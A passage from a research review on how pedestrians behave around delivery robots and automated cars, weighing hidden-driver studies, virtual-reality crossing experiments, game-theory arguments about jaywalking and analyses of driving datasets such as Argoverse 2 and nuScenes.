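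Comparing TikTok videos with the study by Reeves and colleagues gives only weak evidence that people stop noticing robots after a few years. TikTok users are more likely to post something surprising than a robot that nobody looked at, and Reeves and colleagues could not tell how often a passer-by had met a robot before. People can also ignore a robot they are not used to. Yu and colleagues cite an observation in a park in Utrecht where most people ignored prototype robots that were probably new to them.

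To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to film the same people, or at least the same place, from a robot's first days until people were used to it. None of the studies described here did this. Repeated trials in one experiment, such as those in the gymnasium, mainly show how people learn what a particular robot does. They do not show whether people lose interest over months.

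Researchers could use PeRoI for a rough test of whether curiosity about robots fades, because many of the people at its two sites presumably passed by regularly during the two weeks of recording. If curiosity faded, fewer of them should have approached the robots towards the end. Researchers could compare days but not follow individuals, because anyone who leaves the camera's view and returns gets a new number. They would also need to check that changes in the robot or the place did not explain any difference.

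Different reactions may fade at different rates. Staring, filming and approaching depend on curiosity, so they seem likely to become rarer as robots become common. People make way for a robot mainly because it might not make way for them, and familiarity doesn't change that. In Milton Keynes, people were still stepping aside more than four years after the robots arrived. Human-only data may therefore become a better guide to how many people keep walking, but not to who gives way.

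How quickly people get used to a robot will depend on where they encounter it. Employees who pass the same robot every morning may stop noticing it within weeks. A station hall always has visitors who have never seen one, and a shopping mall has a new group of curious children every year.

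## Cars that seem to have no driver

A pedestrian has much less in common with a car than with a delivery robot. The gymnasium robot weighed 25 kilograms and moved at walking speed. A car of 1,500 kilograms at 50 kilometres per hour has about 6,000 times as much kinetic energy. Two walkers who bump into each other feel it about equally, but a walker hit by a car may die while the people inside are usually unhurt. Cars also keep to lanes, so they avoid people mainly by braking, and traffic law often determines who should go first.

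When two pedestrians' paths cross, the one slightly ahead nearly always goes first, and each does roughly half of the avoiding. A pedestrian at a kerb can't rely on an approaching car to behave this way, and has to decide whether to step out in front of it or wait for a longer gap. That decision never occurs in footage of a station hall, so human-only data are of little use for predicting how people cross the road. They can still help to predict how people walk along the pavement beside it.

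Most studies of pedestrians and automated vehicles compare automated cars with cars that people drive, so they do not test whether crowd data can replace data on people around automated vehicles. That substitution assumes that people react to a human-driven car much as they do to another pedestrian, and to an automated car much as they do to a human-driven one. These studies test only the second assumption. If it holds, designers can use recordings of ordinary traffic, such as the DUT recordings of students and cars in Dalian, but it would not justify using recordings of crowds alone.

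### Hiding the driver

Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) at Stanford University wanted to film people encountering a car with nobody at the wheel for *Ghost Driver*. California did not yet allow such cars on public streets, so the team hid the driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. The driver looked out through thin black fabric and held the steering wheel at the bottom, out of sight. The team also fitted sensors to the roof and put "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers on the doors. Researchers call this a hidden-driver or Wizard of Oz study.

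The cameras recorded 67 people. Forty-nine met the car at a car park exit, where it had to cross a pavement and pedestrians had the right of way. The other 18 met it at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. The costume convinced most of the 30 people who agreed to an interview. Twenty-four had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 believed that it was driving itself.

Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and sometimes moved forward again just as someone was about to cross. Other people slowed down or stopped when the car did this. Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers can expect most pedestrians to behave normally in front of a driverless car, and that such cars may not need special lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze.

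The study had no ordinary car for comparison, so seven researchers watched the videos together and judged whether people behaved "normally". They would have noticed someone walking around the car, but probably not someone who started crossing half a second late. The car-park exit was an easy place to cross, since the law required the car to stop. Because a person was driving, the study shows how people respond to a driver's seat that looks empty, not how they respond to the way software drives.

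Pedestrians may need to see the driver's face less than one would think. Rothenbücher and colleagues point out that people are used to crossing at night and in other situations where they cannot see the driver. Glare on the windscreen also hides the driver by day. When researchers asked people about approaching cars, 79% noticed when a car had no driver, but only 52% could tell when it had one.

People judged the car differently from a human driver, even if they walked in much the same way around both. Most forgave its mistakes, and one person who was annoyed by it admitted that a human driver would have annoyed them far more. Designers can ignore this difference unless they need to know what people will tolerate as well as where they will walk.

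### Hidden drivers in other countries

Researchers have since used the method in other countries. They kept the deception because announcing a test changed how people behaved. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, people who knew about a test expected to see something special.

The most playful reactions came from Mexico. *Projet AUTOMA-PIED* (Dommes, Olivier and colleagues, 2020) describes a hidden-driver study at car-park entrances on two Mexican campuses, where some pedestrians tested the car's brakes themselves or pushed their friends towards it. Students at Stanford seem only to have taken photographs. Friends on a campus may dare each other to do things they would not do alone on a main road, so the difference is not necessarily national.

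*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, in which pedestrians changed their behaviour when the car seemed to have no driver. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but at a normal car for less time. Perhaps one person in the group noticed the seemingly empty seat and told the others. An AV that predicts people's movements partly from where they look could misjudge such a group, because staring at the car out of curiosity looks much like checking whether it is safe to cross.

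Li and colleagues also showed videos of cars with hidden drivers to 101 people online. Fewer of them believed the car was driving itself than in the field study, and the only significant predictor of belief was whether they had noticed the missing driver. People may therefore react less strongly when a study merely tells them a car is automated than when they see an empty driver's seat on the street.

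In the British study *I, AV*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) saw pedestrians gesture to a car that seemed to have no driver, apparently to thank it or to show that they were going to cross. The pedestrians had learned these customs with human drivers. Recordings of ordinary traffic would therefore have predicted the gestures, but recordings of crowds would not, because people on a pavement rarely use a wave meant to be visible through a windscreen to thank a stranger for letting them pass.

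Age also seems to affect how pedestrians react. Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes a two-day trial in Switzerland in which older pedestrians looked for eye contact with someone responsible for the car and were more afraid of it. Younger people trusted it more or were barely impressed. The studies on university campuses, where many people are young, may therefore underestimate how much an empty driver's seat worries the public.

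### A closed road in Delft

Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, used a closed road in Delft to test whether people cross differently in front of an automated car. A fake driver sat behind the wheel while the passenger drove with a joystick, which left the "driver" free to read a newspaper. In some trials the car also had signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and sides. To compare how the same people responded, the study showed each participant the different versions and a traditional car, from the left and from the right.

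Participants indicated the last moment at which they would still have crossed the road, which researchers call the critical gap, but did not actually cross. They also rated how stressed they felt. Most noticed the newspaper and the signs, believed the car was at least sometimes driving itself, and reported that its appearance had influenced them. But neither the critical gap nor the stress ratings differed significantly between the versions.

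Pedestrians may react in opposite ways that cancel out in the average. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, the journal version of the thesis, suggests that people might hesitate because the driver is reading and cannot make eye contact, or might accept a shorter gap because they assume that an automated car always yields. If half of the participants wanted a gap half a second longer than usual and the other half accepted one half a second shorter, the average would not change, but a car that used it to predict one pedestrian would be wrong by half a second.

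Other comparisons have also found little difference. Dommes and colleagues cite video recordings from another Dutch campus, where people were equally willing to cross whether or not the car was in automated mode. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reported the first results of experiments with an automated shuttle in Chemnitz, Germany. The researchers simulated automated, manual and remote driving and asked participants to rate each encounter, but the mode made no significant difference to the ratings. Higher speeds made participants feel slightly less safe and comfortable, though they found the encounter more efficient.

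In a second Chemnitz experiment, people's impressions depended substantially on how the shuttle braked and where it stopped. Similarly, in the gymnasium, people deferred much less to the same robot once it made room for them. In both places, how the machine moved seems to have mattered more than its being a machine. The Chemnitz results are preliminary, and they concern how people felt about the shuttle rather than when they stepped out in front of it.

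Dommes and colleagues note that the vehicles in these earlier experiments, real or simulated, drove at between 7 and 30 kilometres per hour, mostly in restricted areas with little or no other traffic. A pedestrian may not care who is driving a car at 10 kilometres per hour, because it is easy to get out of its way, but might care a good deal at 50.

### Crossing a virtual street

Virtual reality lets researchers test higher speeds without danger. Dommes and colleagues simulated a street on ten large screens around a strip of floor, so participants could walk across. The road was 5.7 metres wide, with one lane in each direction and no marked crossing. Thirty people aged 21 to 39 and thirty aged 68 to 81 each faced 120 situations, making 7,200 decisions.

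The cars approached at 30 or 50 kilometres per hour and left gaps of one to five seconds. The automated cars were white, with a sensor on the roof and stickers on the body. They always stopped for the participant, while the ordinary cars never braked. The table shows how participants crossed with each combination of cars. The "typical gap" is the gap at which a participant crossed about half the time.

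| Near lane | Far lane | Share of trials in which people crossed | Typical gap | Start before the previous car had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | About 50% | About 3 s | 0.43 s |
| Automated | Ordinary | About 68% | About 2 s | 0.44 s |
| Ordinary | Automated | About 50% | About 3 s | 0.43 s |
| Automated | Automated | Nearly 100% | Not calculated | 0.04 s |

With automated cars in both lanes, people nearly always crossed, but they set off about 0.4 seconds later and took longer to get across. The delay was greatest when the cars had little room to stop, especially among the younger participants. Dommes and colleagues interpret the late starts and slow walking as signs of mistrust.

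The type of car and its behaviour always went together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People may have walked more slowly because the cars had stopped and there was no need to hurry. They may also have started late because they were waiting to see whether the car would stop. A car one second away at 50 kilometres per hour has about 14 metres in which to stop, which takes braking of about 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. Waiting is sensible in that case, whoever is driving. To measure mistrust of automation, the experiment would have needed human-driven cars that braked in the same way, and perhaps a few automated ones that did not.

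The most dangerous combination was an automated car in the near lane and an ordinary one in the far lane. Once the first car stopped, people often stepped out without paying enough attention to the second. This combination, with the ordinary car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, accounted for 53 of the 103 virtual collisions, and 35 of those involved older participants. Older people took an average of 2.27 seconds to cross a lane and younger people 2.12, so a two-second gap left almost no margin.

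A human driver who stops for someone can create the same danger, but the experiment included no such driver. The result is therefore a warning about any car that stops in mixed traffic. It matters for automated vehicles because they may stop more often and more reliably than people do. Testing an AV only for its own collisions with pedestrians would miss the harm, because another car hits the person the AV has just let through.

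Dommes and colleagues also found that young adults made mistakes with ordinary cars that earlier experiments had found only in older people. They suspect that mixing in automated cars made the whole task harder. If so, people may also behave differently around human drivers once automated cars are common, which would make today's recordings of ordinary traffic a less accurate guide to that behaviour.

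### When people's answers and actions differ

Many people seem quite relaxed about automated cars when asked about them in general. Dommes and colleagues cite a British survey in which people considered automated cars much less risky for pedestrians than cars with human drivers. They also cite a 2020 study by Razmi Rad and colleagues, in which people watched videos of approaching vehicles and were more inclined to cross in front of an automated vehicle than a traditional one, though age, gender and familiarity with the technology seemed to play an important role.

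Not all such studies agree. Dommes and colleagues describe another experiment in which people watched 360-degree videos through a headset, and those who recognised a car as automated were less willing to cross. In the team's own virtual-street experiment, participants reported high trust and little stress afterwards, although many had hesitated in front of the cars.

People answering a questionnaire or watching a video can say they would cross without risking injury. They may also be answering about automated cars in general, which they imagine are never driven drunk or distracted. At the kerb, they have to judge whether a particular car is slowing down. Rothenbücher and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in the idea of an automated car from trust in the one in front of you. One of their participants held both attitudes, pointing out that nobody was behind the wheel but also that there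 could be no human error.

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because studies measure different things. Surveys record whether people say they would cross, whereas the virtual-street study also measured when they set off and how fast they walked. People in that study were more willing to cross in front of an automated car but still waited to see it brake, so their late starts could be consistent with the survey results.

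Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, note that people sometimes behave safely around an automated vehicle while feeling unsafe, and that participants in video studies have walked into a virtual car while feeling confident. Surveys and measured behaviour therefore can't replace each other. A planner predicting what a pedestrian will do in the next three seconds should rely on measured behaviour, but surveys may give an earlier hint of how habits will change, because people usually form expectations of a technology before they have much contact with it.

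### The crossing game

If pedestrians come to believe that automated cars will always stop, they may walk out in front of them. Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental planning researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed this possibility with game theory in an article that appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises the argument.

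In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who seems willing to die rather than swerve has an advantage, because the other has to give way. Pedestrians usually lose this game against cars, even where they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. They have less reason to give way to an automated car that always follows the law, because it has no driver who could be drunk or distracted.

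In its simplest form, the pedestrian's decision is to cross if

$$B > p\,H,$$

where $B$ is the value of the time saved by not waiting, $p$ is the chance that the car fails to yield and hits the pedestrian, and $H$ is the harm if it does. Suppose crossing now saves 20 seconds. At 18 dollars an hour, that is worth 10 cents. If the pedestrian values the harm of being hit at one million dollars, the decision depends on $p$ as follows.

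| Chance of being hit, $p$ | Expected harm, $pH$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | Wait |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | Wait |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 | Wait |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 cents | Either |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 cent | Cross |

As $p$ approaches zero, the harm stops affecting the decision, and people will cross to save even a second or two. Millard-Ball imagines a future Manhattan in which pedestrians cross wherever they like and automated cars crawl. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his comparison to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities might respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets to pedestrians.

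If this is right, neither crowds nor ordinary traffic can provide suitable data, because the cars' caution changes how people behave. Recordings of people waiting for human drivers would lead engineers to expect people to wait for an automated car too, and that expectation would become less accurate as engineers made the car more cautious.

In this example, the prediction holds only if pedestrians believe that the chance of being hit is below one in ten million, which nobody can learn from experience. Someone who steps out in front of a car five times a day for ten years does so about 18,000 times, and would most likely never be hit whether the chance was one in 100,000 or one in 100 million. People will therefore rely on what they have seen and heard, and one well-publicised death could make them cautious again even if the cars had not changed.

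Software cannot reduce the chance to zero, either. With braking of 7 metres per second squared and no delay, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 5 metres from 30. Anyone who steps out closer than that is in danger no matter how cautiously the car is programmed. Millard-Ball allows for this by assuming that the car can detect people from far enough away and has room to brake, so his prediction is much more convincing for slow streets in city centres than for fast roads.

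People also have to know which cars are automated. While most cars have human drivers, mistaking one of them for an automated car and stepping out in front of it could be fatal. Dommes and colleagues recommend making automated vehicles easy to recognise so that pedestrians know what to expect. In Millard-Ball's game, pedestrians could use the same marking to identify the cars they can safely step in front of.

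Real pedestrians may not make the calculations that game theory assumes. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* tested the theory by linking a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator for 32 pairs of people. Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The drivers were human, so the experiment did not test how people behave around an automated car, but it suggests that game theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

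Some evidence supports the mechanism. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. People who trusted the trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk was the strongest influence on the gap they accepted. Participants still wanted a gap of 5.35 seconds on average, which hardly suggests they expected the trucks to stop. People who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, so they may be the first to take advantage of cautious vehicles.

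### Robotaxis on real streets

Driverless taxis now offer a test of Millard-Ball's prediction, but much of the evidence that people exploit them is anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* begins with an invented scene in which a man in Phoenix walks against the signal in front of a robotaxi from Waymo, the largest American operator. The article claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that the cars will yield even when they have the right of way, but it gives no count of how often this happens.

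Even a measured increase in jaywalking would not prove that robotaxis caused it. Changing Lanes mentions that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020, so people there may cross more freely because the police are less likely to stop them. To separate the two causes, researchers could check whether people step out more often in front of robotaxis than in front of human drivers on the same street.

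Automated shuttles provide better evidence. Dommes and colleagues describe a video study of real shuttles in Greek and French cities, in which some pedestrians who thought they had priority walked into danger at crossings because they assumed the shuttle would stop. This behaviour fits the prediction, but it was rare, and people may make the same assumption about buses with human drivers.

Other reports suggest that the cars yield less reliably than the crossing game assumes. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop while he was trying to use a marked crosswalk on his street. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

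Fowler's count is also anecdotal. It covers one street and one pedestrian, and the summary does not give the number of Waymo cars that did stop or how often human drivers stopped at the same place. Drivers in many cities ignore people waiting at crosswalks, so the robotaxis might have stopped more or less often than the drivers around them.

Still, the report shows that the simple version of the game is incomplete. A car can refuse to yield without hitting anyone, because the pedestrian sees it coming and stays back. Pedestrians therefore gain an advantage only if the car gives way, which takes more than avoiding collisions. If nine out of ten cars drove past Fowler, trying to cross in front of one would save him a tenth of the waiting time on average, however safe he was. A car that predicts whether people will step out keeps some of the bargaining power that Millard-Ball expected it to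 lose, but it depends on that prediction being correct.

The best measurements of robotaxis are of crashes. The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* describes Waymo's analysis of 56.7 million miles of automated driving, which found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did.

A 92% reduction might not be enough to get a careful pedestrian to cross in the crossing game. If the chance of being hit is 1 in 100,000 with a human driver, it would fall to 1 in 1.25 million, and the expected harm would fall from 10 dollars to 80 cents. That is still eight times what 20 seconds are worth in the example, so the pedestrian would keep waiting. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's figure is a rate per mile, not the chance that a car hits someone who has just stepped out.

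Crash rates also can't show whether people take advantage of the cars. Pedestrians could be stepping out in front of robotaxis twice as often, yet crashes could still fall because the cars react quickly. Journeys would be slower, but no crash report would record the change in behaviour. That change would show up in how often the cars brake for people who don't have the right of way, and in whether this becomes more common as residents get used to the cars. Waymo's cars have the sensors to measure this, and could also record how the same pedestrians treat human drivers in the next lane.

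## Pedestrians near automated cars in recorded traffic

Test cars that collect data for self-driving software record people crossing in front of them and in front of nearby cars. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 250,000 such recordings from six American cities. Each recording lasts eleven seconds and gives the position, direction and speed of the test car and surrounding road users ten times a second.

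Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, used the dataset to test directly whether data on pedestrians near one kind of vehicle can replace data on pedestrians near another. They trained one pedestrian model on encounters with the recording car, which they label the AV, and another on encounters with other cars, then tested each model on the other's encounters. Near the recording car, the model trained on other cars produced walking speeds twice those of real people.

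This is weaker evidence against using recordings of ordinary traffic to design automated vehicles than it appears, because the recording car differed from the others in several ways and software may not have been driving it. Like the hidden-driver studies, the test also included no recordings of crowds.

### Choosing the encounters

Pu and colleagues first looked for cases where a pedestrian's path came within 0.1 metres of a car's path. The pedestrian and the car did not have to be there at the same time, so someone who crossed a few seconds before the car arrived could qualify.

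They then estimated the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the point where its predicted path met the pedestrian's. Straight-line forecasts work poorly for a car turning at a junction, so the team extended the car's path as an arc through its last three positions and the pedestrian's path as a parabola. They kept an encounter if the time to collision stayed below five seconds for at least one second.

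This left 411 encounters with the recording car and 2,404 with other cars, lasting about 2.2 seconds on average in both groups. Many of them were probably ordinary crossings, though the team calls them safety-critical. The five-second limit is generous. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour is still 42 metres away when it is five seconds from the pedestrian, and people on Dommes and colleagues' virtual street crossed about half the time when the gap was three seconds.

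### A simulated pedestrian

Ten times a second, each model receives the pedestrian's velocity, the distance to the car and the difference between their velocities, all measured in two directions. It uses the last second of these measurements to calculate an acceleration in each direction, which determines where the simulated pedestrian goes next. Its inputs don't include traffic lights, crosswalks or where the pedestrian is looking.

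The models learned by reinforcement learning. They lost 200 points for a collision and gained 100 for reaching the destination. At every other step, the version that worked best received

$$R=-\frac{|\hat v_x-v_x|}{|v_x|}-\frac{|\hat v_y-v_y|}{|v_y|},$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the real person's velocities in the two directions and $\hat v_x$ and $\hat v_y$ are the model's. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Most of the reward therefore comes from copying the recorded person. Because the errors are relative, being wrong by 0.1 metres per second costs 0.1 points if the person is moving at 1 metre per second in that direction, but a whole point at 0.1 metres per second. The training gives most weight to moments when people hardly move.

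When tested on the kind of encounter they were trained on, the models had average displacement errors of 0.65 metres near the recording car and 0.64 metres near other cars. They beat all the other methods Pu and colleagues tried, but most of those were very weak. Near the recording car, predicting that everyone stands still would give a velocity error of at most about 1.25 metres per second in either of the two directions. Six of the nine competing methods did worse than that in the first direction, where an ordinary neural network had an error of 3.68 metres per second. The team did not test the constant-velocity model, which would have been a more useful comparison.

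### Slightly quicker reactions

Pu and colleagues report that people reacted sooner to the recording car than to other cars. The researchers measured reaction time as the delay at which a pedestrian's acceleration best matched the car's earlier acceleration. Near the recording car, most delays were between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. Near other cars, delays were longer on average and varied more.

The difference is small. At any given delay, the share of people who had already reacted differs between the groups by at most about 8 percentage points. The team reports 411 delays for each group, and with that many, a gap this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The published significance levels are consistent with about 5,000 delays per group, so the calculation may have treated many moments from the same encounters as independent.

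The method also comes from research on drivers following another car, who tend to brake when the car in front does. A pedestrian may instead speed up when a car slows down, because it is now safe to cross. The best-matching delay is then a poor indication of when the person reacted.

### Swapping the two models

Pu and colleagues swapped the two models, running each in the encounters the other was trained on. The table compares each model's walking speeds with those of the real people, in metres per second. The spread is the standard deviation.

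| Car in the encounter | Model learned from | Real mean speed | Model's mean speed | Real spread | Model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording car | Other cars | 1.08 | 2.17 | 0.62 | 3.05 |
| Other cars | Recording car | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.17 |

The team writes that in the second case the mean speed fell by 14.7% and the variability rose by 25.7%, but its table shows a fall of about 6% and a rise of about 63%. The model trained on encounters with the recording car therefore got the average speed near other cars nearly right, although it was trained on far fewer encounters.

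The first case is much worse, but it is hard to attribute this to a difference in how people treat the two kinds of car. People near other cars walked at 1.28 metres per second. If the model had reproduced that speed, it would have been wrong by about 0.2 metres per second. Instead, it produced a jogging pace, well above the average in either set of recordings.

The spread also suggests that the model was failing in situations unlike those it had learned from. If nine in ten simulated pedestrians walked at 1.3 metres per second and the tenth ran at 10, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter, the mean would be 2.17 and the spread 2.6, still less than the spread in the table. A few extreme speeds do not explain everything, because Pu and colleagues describe the simulated speeds as concentrated between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. The model outputs accelerations, so its errors also accumulate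 in the speed. If its acceleration is 1 metre per second squared too high throughout a 2.2-second encounter, the average speed is 1.1 metres per second too high.

A designer who relied on this model would get bad forecasts near the recording car, whatever the reason. To attribute the errors to training on data from other cars, we would need to know how much accuracy drops when the training and test data differ but the kind of car stays the same. The team could have measured this by, for example, training a model on pedestrians near other cars in some of the cities and testing it on pedestrians near other cars in the rest.

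An experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows that such damage can be large. They trained a vehicle-forecasting program on their new recordings and tested it on the older Argoverse dataset. Its final error was 2.05 metres, compared with 1.14 metres when it was trained on the older data. Both datasets came from Argo's test fleet, but they differed in their cities, how the company chose scenes and how far ahead the program had to forecast.

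### Other differences between the cars

The recording car measures its own position precisely but has to estimate everyone else's from its sensors. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2*, warn that the estimated speeds can be inconsistent with the estimated positions. Pedestrians near other cars may also be further from the sensors than those near the recording car, or partly hidden.

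The accelerations in the data suggest that this matters. On average, pedestrians accelerated or braked at 2.91 metres per second squared near other cars and at 1.38 near the recording car. Someone who walks at 1.28 metres per second and brakes at 2.91 stops in less than half a second, so people can't have moved like this for most of an encounter. Tracking errors could easily produce such numbers. If every speed is off by a random 0.1 metres per second, a person walking steadily appears to accelerate by about 1.4 metres per second squared from one frame to the next. Pu and colleagues removed records with speeds above 90 metres per second or accelerations above 7 metres per second squared, but the speed cutoff, equal to 324 kilometres per hour, is too high to be useful for pedestrians.

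The cars may also have driven differently. Li, Jiao and colleagues found that the recording car took significantly longer to get through conflicts at junctions, and attributed this to its conservative driving. As on the virtual street, people may have walked slowly because the car gave them time, regardless of whether a human or a computer was driving. The model trained on other cars may have had few or no examples of such cautious driving, in which case its output for these encounters would be extrapolation.

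Argo's choice of scenes could have added another difference. Wilson and colleagues selected recordings using a score that was higher for sharp turns, hard acceleration and paths that crossed the recording car's intended route. Some pedestrians are therefore in the dataset because they crossed in front of that car, while others may be there because somebody nearby did something unusual.

The simulated car replays its recorded movement, so it may brake for a real person who stepped out while the simulated pedestrian is still standing at the kerb. The model can therefore show how a pedestrian responds to a car approaching in a given way, but not how the two would have decided who goes first.

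This weakens the last part of the study, in which Pu and colleagues used the models to generate 29,934 encounters with the recording car and the same number with other cars. Pedestrians gave way in 46% of encounters with the recording car and 37% of those with other cars. When both parties moved faster than 3.5 metres per second, 77% of encounters with the recording car came within two seconds of a collision, compared with 85% for other cars. The large number of encounters adds no new evidence about people, because every simulated pedestrian follows a policy learned from the original recordings. The simulated pedestrians were also unexpectedly fast. With the recording car, the largest group entered the encounter at between 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second, about twice the recorded average, even though the pedestrian model was paired with the car it was meant for. If the model itself produced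 these speeds, it makes people run even without a swap.

Simulated cars that respond to pedestrians would avoid the problem of replay. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated pedestrian in a traffic simulator that keeps running as the pedestrian moves. The reward balances safety against waiting, effort and getting across. The pedestrian has a limited, noisy view of the traffic and chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to walk, run, stop or step back. The trained pedestrian shows several habits known from real crossings, such as accepting smaller gaps after a long wait. But the model does not learn from recordings how people treat automated cars, so researchers would need data on real encounters to find out whether it should behave differently near these cars.

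### Who was driving

Any comparison would need to establish that software was driving the "AV". Wilson and colleagues describe Argo's cars as a self-driving fleet on normal operations in 2020 and 2021, but do not say whether a person or the software was in control. Li, Jiao and colleagues list the automated mode as switched on, which is probably right for at least some of the driving, though the dataset's description does not confirm it.

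Human drivers also controlled the cars that recorded nuScenes, another widely used dataset. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include makers of the dataset, says the cars were "driven non-autonomously by expert drivers", although its own summary mentions a "fully autonomous vehicle". The cars were two Renault Zoes from a company that had run a self-driving taxi pilot in Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, advertised its "full autonomous vehicle sensor suite", a phrase that describes the equipment but not who was driving.

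Researchers disagree about whether the Waymo Open Dataset contains only automated driving. Li, Jiao and colleagues list it as automated. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a mixture of human and automated driving, with no labels to tell them apart. *PAVE* describes nuScenes the same way, but the makers of nuScenes contradict that description, so the entry for Waymo may also be unreliable. If the Waymo entry is correct, researchers cannot use the public data to separate how people respond to Waymo's software from how they respond to its human drivers.

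In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) used nuScenes data to study 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording car away from junctions. They tried to predict from one second to the next whether each person would speed up or slow down. They describe these people as meeting an autonomous vehicle, but an expert human was driving the car, which was fitted with many sensors. The results may be evidence of how people cross in front of a strange-looking car, but not of how they respond to automated driving.

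Their results are also a weak description of crossing in general. The model was right 58% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "slow down". Part of the difficulty is the low threshold for slowing down. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second met it by falling about 1.3 centimetres short of that pace over the next second, so small errors in the recorded positions could change the label. There was no comparison with other cars, although nuScenes contains many.

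Recordings that show whether a person or software was driving could help separate the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of how it drives. The nuScenes cars carried the equipment of an automated car but had human drivers, so any difference between people's responses to them and to ordinary cars would mainly reflect appearance. *PAVE* contains more than 140 hours of recordings from production cars by Tesla, XPeng and others, and marks whether the person or the software was driving in each segment. Someone sits in the driver's seat either way, so pedestrians would rarely know which was driving, and any change in how they walk should come from how the car moves. However, the dataset marks pedestrians only as boxes in camera images, so researchers would have to estimate their paths in metres.

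### Other comparisons of recorded paths

The most careful comparison of people's paths near the recording car and near other cars also uses Argoverse 2. Li, Jiao and colleagues extracted more than 5,000 conflicts at junctions that involved the recording car and 16,000 that did not. They corrected the recording car's paths separately from everyone else's, and their method includes checking that the two groups met similar traffic before comparing them. Human drivers showed no significant difference in the chosen measures of safety and efficiency. Pedestrians adjusted in various ways, and some were more cautious near the recording car.

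This agrees with the slower walking in Pu and colleagues' recordings, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams studied the same cars in the same cities. It is also unclear whether the pedestrians were responding to the sensors and logos, to cautious driving or to automation itself. In 2023, Lanzaro, Sayed and Fu compared the two kinds of encounter using extreme value theory, which estimates crash risk from the most dangerous near misses. Pu and colleagues cite this work but do not compare their results with it.

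A fixed camera avoids the tracking problem because it records every vehicle from the same place. Researchers who used street cameras at a crossing without traffic lights found more severe conflicts with human-driven vehicles than with automated ones, and suggested that this was because the automated vehicles were programmed to be cautious. If so, much of the difference came from how the vehicles drove, and pedestrians may have behaved in much the same way around both kinds. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) points out that experiments that hide the driver have not settled whether pedestrians treat the two differently either.

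Another team removed the doubt about who was driving by having a car from the company Pony AI repeatedly pass a zebra crossing under software control, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. A safety driver sat in the front but never intervened, and a roof light showed that the car was in automated mode. A street camera at such a crossing could track people in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars with the same accuracy. To separate the effect of the light from the effect of the automated driving, the researchers would also need some passes with the light on and a person driving.

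## Navigation software that counts on people to make way

The designer of a robot's navigation software has to assume how much of the work of avoiding collisions people will do. If the designer assumes too little, the robot may stop in front of a crowd that would have let it through, and if the designer assumes too much, it may drive into someone who doesn't step aside. Human-only data show how people share this work with each other, and a designer who applies the same share to a robot can make either mistake.

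### Why a cautious robot gets stuck

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied the freezing robot problem, in which the planner (the part of the software that chooses the robot's path) rates every way through a crowd as unsafe. The robot may then stop or make an unnecessary detour.

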